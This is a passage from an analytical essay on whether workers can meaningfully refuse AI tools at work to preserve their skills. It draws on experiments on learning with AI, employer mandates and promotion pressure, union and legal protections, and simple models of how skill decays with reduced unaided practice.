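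The outage results also measure how quickly workers finished a chat, not how well they solved the problem. Answering customers faster is useful, but a supervisor needs to notice when the AI's suggestion is wrong, and someone who learned the job by copying the AI might copy its mistakes too. The most skilled workers gained no speed from the AI, and their customers became slightly less satisfied, so the AI may have been a better teacher for beginners than for the experts who would normally supervise them.

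### When AI teaches and when it replaces learning

Tsipursky suggests the difference lies in what people do with AI's answers. A support worker can change a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and try again in the next chat. A student who copies a complete solution misses the practice the exercise was meant to provide. In a school mathematics trial that Tsipursky discusses, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam without it, while those who used a tutor designed to make them think did not.

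This would also explain much of the programming evidence. When the AI's code worked the first time, Shen and Tamkin's participants could finish without learning why it worked. They also had only two tasks, while a support worker has many similar conversations in a week. On average, support workers followed fewer than two in five of their AI's suggestions, and it normally made none in 30 to 40 percent of chats, so they kept practicing without help. That practice cannot be the whole explanation, because the workers who followed the AI most closely learned the most.

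People's goals matter too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only a randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students. A week later, it was still 3.9 points ahead.

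Students in this experiment could decide whether to use AI, which makes it closer to an opt-in rule than Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which encouraged the AI group to use the assistant. About 70 percent used AI. Of those who did, most used it mainly to explain ideas, and only 9 percent used it mainly to write the essay. Students who had AI write their essays had lost their advantage a week later, but they had chosen how to use it, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between Shen and Tamkin's six groups.

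Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to how well they did. The students spent about as long studying with AI as without it, but used it to shift time from writing to reading and searching. In the programming experiments, by contrast, people with AI tended to finish sooner and stop. An employer who rewards workers only for finishing tasks would create conditions more like the programming experiments, even if AI use were optional.

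The difference may come partly from the type of knowledge tested. An AI system can explain gene editing well enough for someone to answer questions about it, but debugging is something people learn largely by doing. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge and essay writing, while the largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was in finding faults, the skill closest to supervising AI.

Prior knowledge also seems to affect how much people learn, but not always in the same way. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. In customer service, beginners learned the most. Senior lawyers may know enough to judge which parts of a draft are worth copying, whereas a support worker can tell from the customer's reply whether an answer worked.

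AI designed for teaching can help people learn. In a trial with 7,200 students, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students did better in supervised exams when instructors created AI tools for their own courses. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes a similar system for programmers, which uses a coding agent's reasoning to give them short lessons while they work. But most companies buy coding agents to get software written, whereas instructors have a duty to teach.

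The evidence from programming therefore supports a narrower version of the premise that AI use displaces practice. AI can keep a beginner from learning a skill when it does the part of the work that would have taught her, but it can also explain things she would have struggled to learn alone. An opt-in rule leaves the choice to her, and avoiding AI altogether may not always be the best way to learn. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who delegated finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked conceptual questions, but scored 26 percentage points lower. A junior engineer under pressure to finish would notice the time she saved long before she noticed what she hadn't learned.

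## Whether workers can refuse AI in practice

An opt-in rule can protect workers' practice of their skills only if they can actually refuse AI. A worker has a formal right to refuse if her employer may not order her to use it. Her freedom to refuse in practice depends on whether refusing means longer hours, a lost promotion or a risk to her job.

Few employers explicitly require workers to use AI. A SurveyMonkey (2026) poll with the broadcaster CNBC found that 6 percent of workers were at companies that required it. Another 34 percent said it was optional, and 55 percent said their company had no official policy. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* also puts the share of American workers whose employer requires AI at 6 percent. A rule that banned only explicit orders to use AI would therefore change little for most workers at first.

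An opt-in clause in a union contract would protect workers if their employer later decided to make AI mandatory. Journalists at Law360, a legal news service, had no such clause. They could choose whether to use an AI tool that checked stories for bias until May 15, 2025, when the editor-in-chief emailed their union to say that AI tools were now mandatory for all stories, *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered “bias” tool* (Roush, 2025) reports. The order also covered drafting headlines and editing. More than 90 percent of the union signed a petition to make the bias tool "completely voluntary", according to beSpacific's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories*.

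### Pressure without an order

An employer can set a target that workers can hardly meet without AI. Bekele (2025), in *Not everyone wants to use AI*, interviewed Noella Williams about a former job as a social media coordinator, in which she had to produce around 15 posts a day. Her employer encouraged but did not formally require her to write them with ChatGPT. Williams, who objects to AI's environmental impact, said she could keep up only by using it. This is one person's account, but the e-commerce company Shopify has put similar pressure on whole teams. In a memo that leaked in 2025, its chief executive told teams to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more resources. A team that preferred to work without AI would struggle to get extra staff to make up for its slower pace.

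Promotion criteria can penalize workers for refusing AI even if they meet every target. In February 2026, the consulting firm Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, later said that workers who fail to use AI could miss a promotion or lose their job, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *If you want to get promoted*. KPMG and Ring also link AI use to advancement or pay, according to Burleigh (2026) in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI in their year-end reviews but gives no credit for time saved, according to Stoller (2026) in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. An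 employee there might lose marks for refusing AI even if she worked just as fast without it.

Accenture also counts some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that other employers require staff to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process. Such counts make refusal visible, but they are a poor measure of how much work people hand over to AI. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later feel devalued and find ways to "mindlessly check the box". Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) describes a similar problem at Amazon. A worker who ran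 pointless queries to meet a token count could still do the real work herself and stay in practice, but she would waste time and have to mislead her employer.

Workers also feel pressure to keep up with colleagues who use AI. In a 2026 American Psychological Association survey, 37 percent of workers worried about falling behind colleagues if they didn't use AI (Osmonbekov, 2026, *As bosses push workers to use AI*). CPA Practice Advisor's *43% of Workers Say Their AI Skills Are Behind What They Need* reports that 39 percent of workers were concerned that faster adopters would gain an advantage, though only 12 percent were very concerned. At McClatchy's Idaho Statesman newspaper, managers track page views, and an AI tool repackages reporters' stories for different audiences. Reporters there feared that they would fall behind if they kept their names off the AI versions, according to CJR's *Fighting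 the Machine* (2026).

Pressure from clients is harder to document, because a client can ask for quick results without mentioning AI. Accenture says serving its clients well requires the latest tools. An opt-in rule binds the structural engineer's employer but not its clients. If a rival firm uses AI to deliver the same calculations in half the time, clients may start to expect that speed from her firm too.

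Finally, workers may lose the means to work without AI. Microsoft has added its Copilot assistant to Word and Excel, and Google puts AI summaries above its search results. Bekele cites a study by the design scholars Maudet, Beignon and Thibault, who found that companies make AI features easy to trigger and hard to turn off. Workers may also lose human help. In the SurveyMonkey poll, 23 percent of AI users said they had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. A beginner who refuses AI may therefore get less help from experienced colleagues than she would have before they started using it.

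### How targets rise as colleagues adopt AI

In a hypothetical example, each member of a team handles 8 cases in an eight-hour day without AI and 12 with it. Their employer never tells anyone to use AI, but it sets everyone's daily target at the team's average output. If half the team uses AI, the average is 10, so a worker who refuses must work ten hours instead of eight to meet the target.

If *a* is the share of the team that uses AI, the target is 8 + 4*a*. Each person who adopts AI therefore raises the target, which makes it harder for everyone else to refuse.

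| Share of team using AI | Daily target | Hours needed without any AI | Most hours she can work unaided in an eight-hour day and still meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A quarter | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Half | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Three-quarters | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Nearly everyone | About 12 | About 12 | Almost none |

The last column shows a worker who uses AI for part of the day. She completes one case an hour without AI and one and a half with it, so four hours of each gives her the 10 cases she needs. In general, the share of the day she must spend using AI equals the share of her coworkers who use it. In the model of skill by Frigerio and colleagues, with a floor of zero, a worker who needed a skill of 0.7 to supervise would fall below that level if more than 30 percent of her coworkers used AI, unless she worked longer hours.

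The target can also rise without anyone else adopting AI. Suppose the half of the team that refuses stays late to meet a target of 10 cases each, while the AI users still complete 12. The average is then 11. If the employer raises the target to 11, the refusers must stay even later to meet it, and the next average is 11.5. The target approaches 12 because the employer counts cases but not the hours they took. The target would stay at 10 if the AI users stopped work after 10 cases.

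For most workers today, the gap is probably much smaller than in this example. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports how many more hours American AI users thought they would have needed that week without AI. A quarter said less than one hour, and 31 percent said one to two. So for more than half of them, AI saved no more than about 5 percent of a 40-hour week. A worker could make up that time by working up to 24 extra minutes a day, which is annoying but possible. These are people's own estimates, however, and many of them may have used AI for only a small part of their work. Workers who refused AI would fall much further behind in a job where it can do most of the tasks, and the gap will grow as the systems improve.

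Employers appear to be raising their expectations. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 workers in March and April 2026. Half said AI tools had raised performance expectations, and 54 percent said the pace of work had increased. Seventy percent of directors and more senior staff reported higher expectations, but only 35 percent of workers without management duties did, so many ordinary workers may not yet face them.

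### Who declines AI and why

Many people do manage to avoid AI. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Even at organisations that provided AI tools, fewer than half of non-managers used them more than a few times a month. The table gives the reasons chosen by people at these organisations who never used AI at work and by those who used it infrequently. Respondents could choose more than one reason.

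| Reason | Never use AI | Use it infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Worry about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

None of these reasons is specifically about keeping a skill, though the first could include it. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI weekly for mundane tasks but makes her own presentation slides. "I don't need help because it took me time to hone up my skill," she said in *I don’t need help* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026). She seems to have the kind of choice the argument for opt-in rules requires.

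These figures could make refusal look easier than it is, because they cover people who succeeded in avoiding AI and leave out those who wanted to avoid it but gave in. Some people also refuse secretly. In a survey of 918 employed adults by Omni Calculator, a commercial website, 26 percent said they had avoided AI without telling their manager or team, mostly out of pride in their own work. They must have been able to do their jobs without it, but they may not have felt free to say so.

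Managers' attitudes seem to affect whether employees use AI. Kemp reports that 78 percent of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Encouragement may lead people to use AI, but managers may also support it more in jobs where it is more useful.

Refusing may be hardest for people who still have the most to learn. In the SHRM survey, 45 percent of entry-level and early-career workers reported pressure to use AI. Workers traced such pressure to leaders (38 percent), direct managers (36 percent) and themselves (37 percent). An opt-in rule can do little about the pressure workers put on themselves. Three executives at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times that senior managers and partners were harder to persuade than junior staff. If so, people who already have the skill to supervise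 AI are freer to keep practising than those still acquiring it. However, Gallup found that frequent AI use was more common among leaders, at 67 percent where AI was available. Kemp attributes part of that difference to desk work that suits AI.

### What refusal costs other people

Employers have good reasons to want workers to use AI. About two-thirds of workers at organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup it had made them more productive. Suppose the team in the earlier example has ten members, and its employer lets five of them work unaided with a target of 8 cases a day. The team completes 100 cases a day instead of the 120 it could if everyone used AI. Customers then wait longer, the firm pays for more staff, or colleagues take on the other 20 cases.

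Refusing AI can have worse consequences than a delay. Doctors at the Veterans Health Administration found more adenomas after their facilities received AI. A doctor who refused such a system to keep up her own skills might miss growths that it would have helped her find. Any harm would fall on her patients, who would have had no say in her decision.

Some refusals may also rest on mistaken beliefs. Thirty-nine percent of non-users in the Gallup survey doubted that AI could help with their work, but only about a quarter said they had tried it at work and found it unhelpful. Some doubters may never have used the tools they were judging, and others may have tried an older, weaker version. An employer could reasonably ask them to test a current tool for a few weeks before deciding.

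But workers who refuse AI are sometimes right about its faults. Two people familiar with Accenture's policy said some of the tools it wanted staff to use were "broken slop generators". Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer in Louisiana, uses ChatGPT to make letters more diplomatic, but told O'Brien and Sanders that AI made up information when she tried it for legal research. Her selective use is probably better for her clients than refusing AI entirely or being required to use it for everything. An employer that enforces a mandate by counting log-ins cannot tell from the count whether a worker avoids a tool because they misunderstand it or because they have found its faults.

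Some employers also object to fixing rules in a contract that lasts several years. A ProPublica executive told CJR that it was too soon to know how AI tools would develop. That uncertainty is a reason to review a clause regularly, but it affects workers too, because a journalist who gives up the right to refuse can't predict what her employer will later ask her to do with AI.

### What would make refusal affordable

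The most direct remedy is a separate target for unaided work. *The Right Against AI*, an essay by codingutopia, proposes that employers judge workers by what a person without AI could do in the same time. In the example, the target for someone who refused AI would stay at 8 cases, however many colleagues adopted it. An employer could also set the target by the hour, expecting 1 case for each unaided hour and 1.5 for each hour with AI. A worker who split her day equally would then need to complete 10 cases, regardless of how many colleagues used AI. The employer would need a reliable estimate of unaided speed, which would become harder to get as fewer people worked without AI.

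Codingutopia doubts that such a right would be enough, since some workers would use AI anyway to make their jobs more secure. Separate targets would not prevent this, because an employer deciding whom to promote or dismiss could still prefer the person who completed 12 cases to the one who completed 8.

Workers who refuse to use AI would need protection from being passed over for promotion or chosen for layoffs, as well as from being fired. The screenwriters' contract forbids a company to require AI "as a condition of employment", but it isn't clear that similar wording would stop a firm from promoting only people who used it. The federal override bill would limit the sharing of data about individual clinicians, and an opt-in rule could similarly keep individual log-in and token counts out of performance reviews.

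Refusing AI can lower a worker's earnings when pay depends on output. If the employer paid a fixed amount per case, a worker who completed eight cases a day without AI would earn a third less than a colleague who completed 12 with it. Hourly pay would remove that difference, but a bonus for using AI would create another. In the SHRM survey, workers who had seen employers offer money for adopting AI rated these incentives among the most effective ways to encourage its use. A worker is formally free to turn down a bonus, but she gives up money to keep practicing without AI.

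American workers without a union have one narrow legal way to refuse AI. They can seek an exemption under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which protects religious beliefs and some non-religious ones. David Durman, an administrator at the University of Kentucky, obtained one in 2026. He is a Humanist and objected to handing over his judgement to a machine. The university had not required him to use AI, but he wanted protection in case it did. According to Futurism, Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, had already obtained a religious exemption from using AI at work.

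Employers can refuse such requests if granting them would cause "substantial increased costs", a test that Seyfarth, a law firm, says is difficult to apply to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* reports that an engineer may be harder to exempt than someone who uses AI only occasionally. The law does not protect personal preferences, so a worker who refused AI only to keep up their skills would probably have no claim. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) reports that Durman's and Maus's employers agreed to their requests, so neither case set a legal precedent.

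Unions can enforce a broader right, but most of their disputes so far have not been about refusing AI. The Politico arbitration was about the company's failure to give notice and bargain (Wang, 2025). Technology workers at The New York Times filed grievances in May 2026 over AI that they said monitored their performance (Flood, 2026, *New York Times accused of deploying AI surveillance on tech staff*). In Ohio, journalists at two newspapers demanded that their employer take their names off stories involving an AI tool (The NewsGuild, 2026, *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns*). Removing a byline may protect a reporter's reputation, but it doesn't give her more practice at writing.

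No known arbitration ruling yet settles whether an employer may discipline someone for refusing to use AI. The closest case is at McClatchy, where several unions had filed grievances by April 2026, arguing that the company introduced its repackaging tool without the notice their contracts required. By December the dispute had extended to compulsory use. Buchanan (2026), in *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers*, reports that unions at five newspapers say the company's requirement to use an AI tool violates their contracts, and that the tool has made errors.

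Most workers could not bring such a case. Unions represent only 11.2 percent of American workers, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), and the share is 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. SHRM lists information, finance and professional services among the industries that have adopted AI most widely. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* urges Congress to make bargaining easier, but even workers with a union may not get the terms they want. Without an enforceable contract, the engineer's right to refuse might be only a company policy that her employer could easily withdraw.

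## Whether people free to refuse AI practise enough

Suppose the engineer's firm removes every penalty for refusing AI. Unaided work has its own target, promotions do not depend on AI use, and clients are willing to wait. Even then, an opt-in rule preserves her skill only if she chooses to do enough unaided work to stay capable of checking the AI.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people could ignore the AI help they were given and were then tested without it. Most participants were students or paid volunteers, so they had less at stake than an engineer whose career depends on her judgement.

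### Help on demand and rationed help

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani compared free use of AI with rationed use in a 12-week chess course. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year. They practised against a chess program set to their level and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

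*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, describes two randomly chosen groups of students. Both groups got an automatic alert when a position contained an important opportunity, but the alert did not reveal the move. After the student moved, the software either confirmed that the move was best or showed what the student had missed. One group could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

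Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students with a button for requesting AI help improved their performance by 30 percent, and those without it by 64 percent. Students with the button asked for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 by the last. They also played 24 percent fewer training games than the other group, but this probably explains less than half of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 percent fewer would have reduced it from 64 to about 49 percent.

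Pressing the button for help did the most harm in positions that were difficult but within the student's ability, and made little difference in trivial or nearly impossible ones. By analogy, the engineer would lose most by handing over the calculations she could do herself with some effort.

The gap remained when the researchers retested the students weeks later. The students knew they were relying on the button too much. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on", according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. When asked what they would want in future training, 40 percent of the students with the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer.

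Both groups received some AI help, so the experiment does not compare using AI with refusing it. Glessmer points out that both also improved more than club members who had not taken part. A chess program gives better answers than most workplace AI tools, so the button may have been unusually tempting. Still, these keen players had joined a course to improve, and access to the answers more than halved their progress.

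Unrestricted access to AI worked better in an experiment with 334 university students in Berlin. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave them 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some got it only after ten minutes of reading, and the rest had only the book. All then took a test without the book or the AI. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the book, and 0.21 higher than those who had to wait, though the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had expected the delay to help.

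Everyone had to study for the full 25 minutes, so these students could not use AI to finish early. The tutor could explain the textbook but could not take the test for them, whereas the chess button made the decision that the student was supposed to practise. The gains were also mainly among students who said they rarely procrastinated. Free access may therefore work well for disciplined people who use AI for explanations.

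Making people use AI has drawbacks too. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes a five-week physics trial in which students had to follow an AI system's recommendations. The strongest students became worse at managing their own learning and did not get significantly better at physics.

### What people do with AI they can ignore

Hamsa and Osbert Bastani also worked on the school mathematics trial that Tsipursky discusses. According to PsyPost, it involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, who spent four 90-minute sessions on practice problems. Compared with students who had only textbooks and notes, those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems but 17 percent lower on the later exam. Nobody had told the students to rely on the chatbot, but Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can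 Harm Learning* that students tried to use it as a "crutch".

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which adults behaved similarly. In the largest, 667 people recruited online solved fraction problems. After three easy problems without help, a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant for the next 11. The assistant already had the solutions, so a user could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

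People who had been given the assistant solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked alone throughout. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 percent, and people given the assistant also skipped more questions. An earlier fractions experiment found a wider gap, 57 percent compared with 74 percent, but its screening for weak participants probably left more of them in the AI group, because they could pass by copying the assistant's answers.

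The people with the assistant in the largest experiment reported how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

The people who declined to use AI did best, but declining it cannot fully explain their result, because the comparison group also worked without AI and solved only 77 percent. Those who declined were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, although the groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems. If the same happens at work, the people who refuse AI will often be those who need the practice least.

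Participants had little reason to learn, since they received a flat fee of $3.40 and faced no penalty for wrong answers. The researchers also tested them only minutes after removing the AI. A professional who wants to stay good at her job might ask the AI for fewer answers and try harder once it was gone.

Many students who did have a reason to learn also seem to have used AI to finish faster. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that AI could solve easily with problems that were harder to hand over, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students came to spend less time on the problems and learned less from them, though no researcher had given them AI or asked them to use it.

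Free access to AI does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes review an experiment with 275 students in which two groups with AI did better on an exercise than a group without it. A supervised test afterwards showed that all three groups had learned about the same amount.

### Why people misjudge the trade

To choose well, the engineer must know how much time AI saves her and how much skill she loses by using it. The loss is hard to judge because she normally sees only what she and the AI produce together. Macnamara and colleagues argue that learners have a similar problem. Learners may think they understand an AI system's answer more deeply than they do, or believe they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the AI suggested. Macnamara and colleagues did not test this theoretical argument.

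*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) offers some support from an experiment with three rounds of logic puzzles, in which people could ask for AI help only in the second round. In the third round, those who had asked for it solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with, but their second-round scores still overstated how well they could do without AI. An engineer who judged her skill by her recent work with AI would overestimate it in the same way.

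People can also overestimate how much time AI saves. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers could still choose not to use it, as under an opt-in rule.

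| Time per task when AI was allowed | Change compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

These programmers were experts doing familiar work, yet they believed a tool had saved them time when it had slowed them down. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The more lasting lesson is that the programmers misjudged their time savings by about 40 percentage points.

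More recent estimates may also be too high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group.

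A worker who overestimates the time AI saves and underestimates the skill she loses will use it more than she would if she knew the facts. She may also keep relying on a poor tool. Macnamara and colleagues cite reviews of older automation suggesting that, under a heavy workload, an aid does more harm than good once its accuracy falls below about 70 percent. Some people relied on aids so inaccurate that they would have done better with none.

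People also seem to choose the wrong moments to consult AI. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* examined how 52,000 online chess players used AI to review their decisions. The players were far more likely to ask for feedback after succeeding than after failing. Feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse.

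### Programmers who avoided unaided work

METR (2026) ran a second experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first experiment. METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because more people than before had declined to join if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. The Next Web overstated this when it reported that METR could not repeat the study because "Developers refused to participate" without AI.

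Those who did join also avoided some unaided work. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR thought these problems affected only a minority of programmers and tasks. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new ones 4 percent less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR believes the real time savings were larger, because people had held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

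The programmers' behaviour matters for an opt-in rule because it shows that people can become less willing to practise as AI gets better, though they may have been right to avoid slow work at a third of the original pay. Airline pilots had a similar choice and flew few of their approaches by hand. If the engineer avoids unaided work on the tasks where AI saves the most time, she may practise only the small jobs.

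### The cases radiologists kept for themselves

In PRAIM, a German breast-screening study, 119 radiologists could choose whether to use AI for each examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report results for 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each woman's images. The figures imply that radiologists used the AI software for about 40 percent of these readings and their ordinary software for the rest. Some hardly used AI, while others used it most of the time.

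The AI had tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, and the radiologists could see the tags before they chose their software. Some used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. They gave the AI some of the routine work and kept the harder cases, the opposite of what some of METR's programmers did. This is encouraging for opt-in rules, because the harder cases probably exercise more of a radiologist's judgement.

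However, they did not necessarily do this to stay in practice. Enlarging all four images of a patient's breasts at once helps when a case looks suspicious, but the AI software could not do this at first. Notes made in it also did not always display properly at the meetings where radiologists discussed such cases. With better software, they might have kept fewer cases for themselves.

These readings were also partly aided, because a radiologist who sees no "normal" tag on an examination knows that it deserves a closer look. She still practises interpreting difficult images but gets less practice at picking them out from hundreds of ordinary ones.

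The AI made some of its mistakes on cases that these radiologists preferred to read with its help. When at least one radiologist used the AI software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations it had tagged as normal. When neither used it, they found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small and the two sets of patients may have differed, so this is weak evidence that the tags made radiologists less careful. After adjustment for differences between the groups, they found 17.6 percent more cancers overall with AI. The study did not measure whether their unaided skill changed.

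### How the share of unaided work affects skill

A simple model, with illustrative numbers that do not come from any study, can show how much difference the choice might make. Let skill *S* run from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the share of work that a person does unaided. Each month, practice adds 0.10*p*(1 − *S*) to her skill, so she gains less as she approaches full skill. Disuse removes 0.05(1 − *p*)*S*, so she loses more when her skill is higher.

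Her skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss:

0.10*p*(1 − *S*) = 0.05(1 − *p*)*S*

Moving the terms that contain *S* to one side and dividing gives:

*S* = 0.10*p* / [0.10*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)]

This simplifies to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The table shows the results for someone who starts with full skill.

| Share of work done unaided | Skill after one year | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|---|
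| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| None | 0.54 | 0 |

The engineer could easily miss the decline while it was happening. If she does a fifth of her work unaided, her skill falls by only 0.04 in the first month but eventually by two-thirds. The first hours of practice also add the most skill. Going from no unaided work to 20 percent raises her long-run skill by 0.33, while going from 80 to 100 percent raises it by only 0.11. This is consistent with Tatel's finding that occasional practice protects accuracy.

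To keep a skill of 0.7, she would have to do about 54 percent of her work unaided. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, with a floor of zero, she would need to do 70 percent. The figures differ because the model here assumes that practice builds skill twice as fast as disuse erodes it, while theirs uses the same speed for both. Nobody has measured these speeds for most work with AI, so an employer can't yet calculate how much practice is enough.

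### A worker who foresees the loss

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, treat skill much as Frigerio and colleagues do, with a floor of zero, but let someone choose how much a worker uses AI. Her output at any moment is:

(1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

Here *u* is the share of work done with AI. The first term is what she produces herself. In the second, *α* is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, and *β* measures how much more it adds for a skilled user. The benefit shrinks at the rate *γ* as she hands over more, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. Whoever chooses *u* wants the highest total output over time but gives less weight to later years.

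Suppose the AI's net benefit is the same for every level of skill (*β* = 1), and both *α* and *γ* are 1. Suppose also that the worker starts at full skill (1), learns and forgets at a rate of 0.3 a year, and discounts the future by 10 percent a year. Her best choice is then to use AI for 12.5 percent of her work. Her output rises at once from 1 to about 1.11. But her skill slowly falls to 0.875. After about seven years she produces less than she did before AI, and her output eventually settles at about 0.98.

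She could foresee all this and still choose AI, because the gains in the early years outweigh the later losses. Caosun and Aral call this outcome a "steady-state loss". It is one of five regimes in their model:

| Regime | AI use | Long-run result compared with no AI | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The same | Plumbing |
| II | Part of the work | Worse | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts |
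| III | All of the work | Worse | Customer-service scripts |
| IV | Part of the work | Better | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| V | All of the work | Better | Data entry |

The examples are illustrations, and Caosun and Aral did not measure these jobs. They use "trap" to mean that AI leaves a worker worse off over her whole career by her own standards, which is worse than a steady-state loss. This can happen when a manager who cares less about the future than she does decides how much AI she uses. In one of their calculations, a manager who expects to stay for three years would have her use AI for 26 percent of her work, while a worker planning for ten years would choose 14 percent. It can also happen when the firm ignores her other reasons for valuing her skill, such as her own projects outside work.

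A worker who decides for herself whether to use AI never falls into the trap, since she could always have chosen not to use it. This is a good argument for opt-in rules, but it concerns her welfare rather than her ability to supervise. In Regime V she is better off even though her skill falls to zero, which is a problem if someone later asks her to check the AI's work.

The model also leaves out the people who depend on the engineer's skill. Suppose an hour of unaided practice costs her $40 in lost time, raises her future earnings by $30 and reduces the expected harm to people who use her buildings by another $30. The practice is worth $60 in total, but she gets only $30 of that, so she would lose $10 by practising. She may therefore practise too little even if she knows all these figures.

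The same problem appears in the earlier example. If each unit of her skill were worth a third of a unit of output to her clients, the best amount of AI use for everyone together would fall from 12.5 percent to zero. Her own choice would stay at 12.5 percent unless she cared about her clients' losses or had to pay for them. Legal liability or damage to her reputation after a mistake could make her bear some of those losses.

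### The cost of resisting an easy option

Caosun and Aral assume that people can stick to the plan they think best. The chess players could not. They kept asking for moves even though they knew it held them back. In *Taking the Easy Way Out* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine model a junior researcher for whom resisting temptation takes effort. She can choose a short project with an immediate reward or a longer one with a larger reward later, and she learns only if she works without AI.

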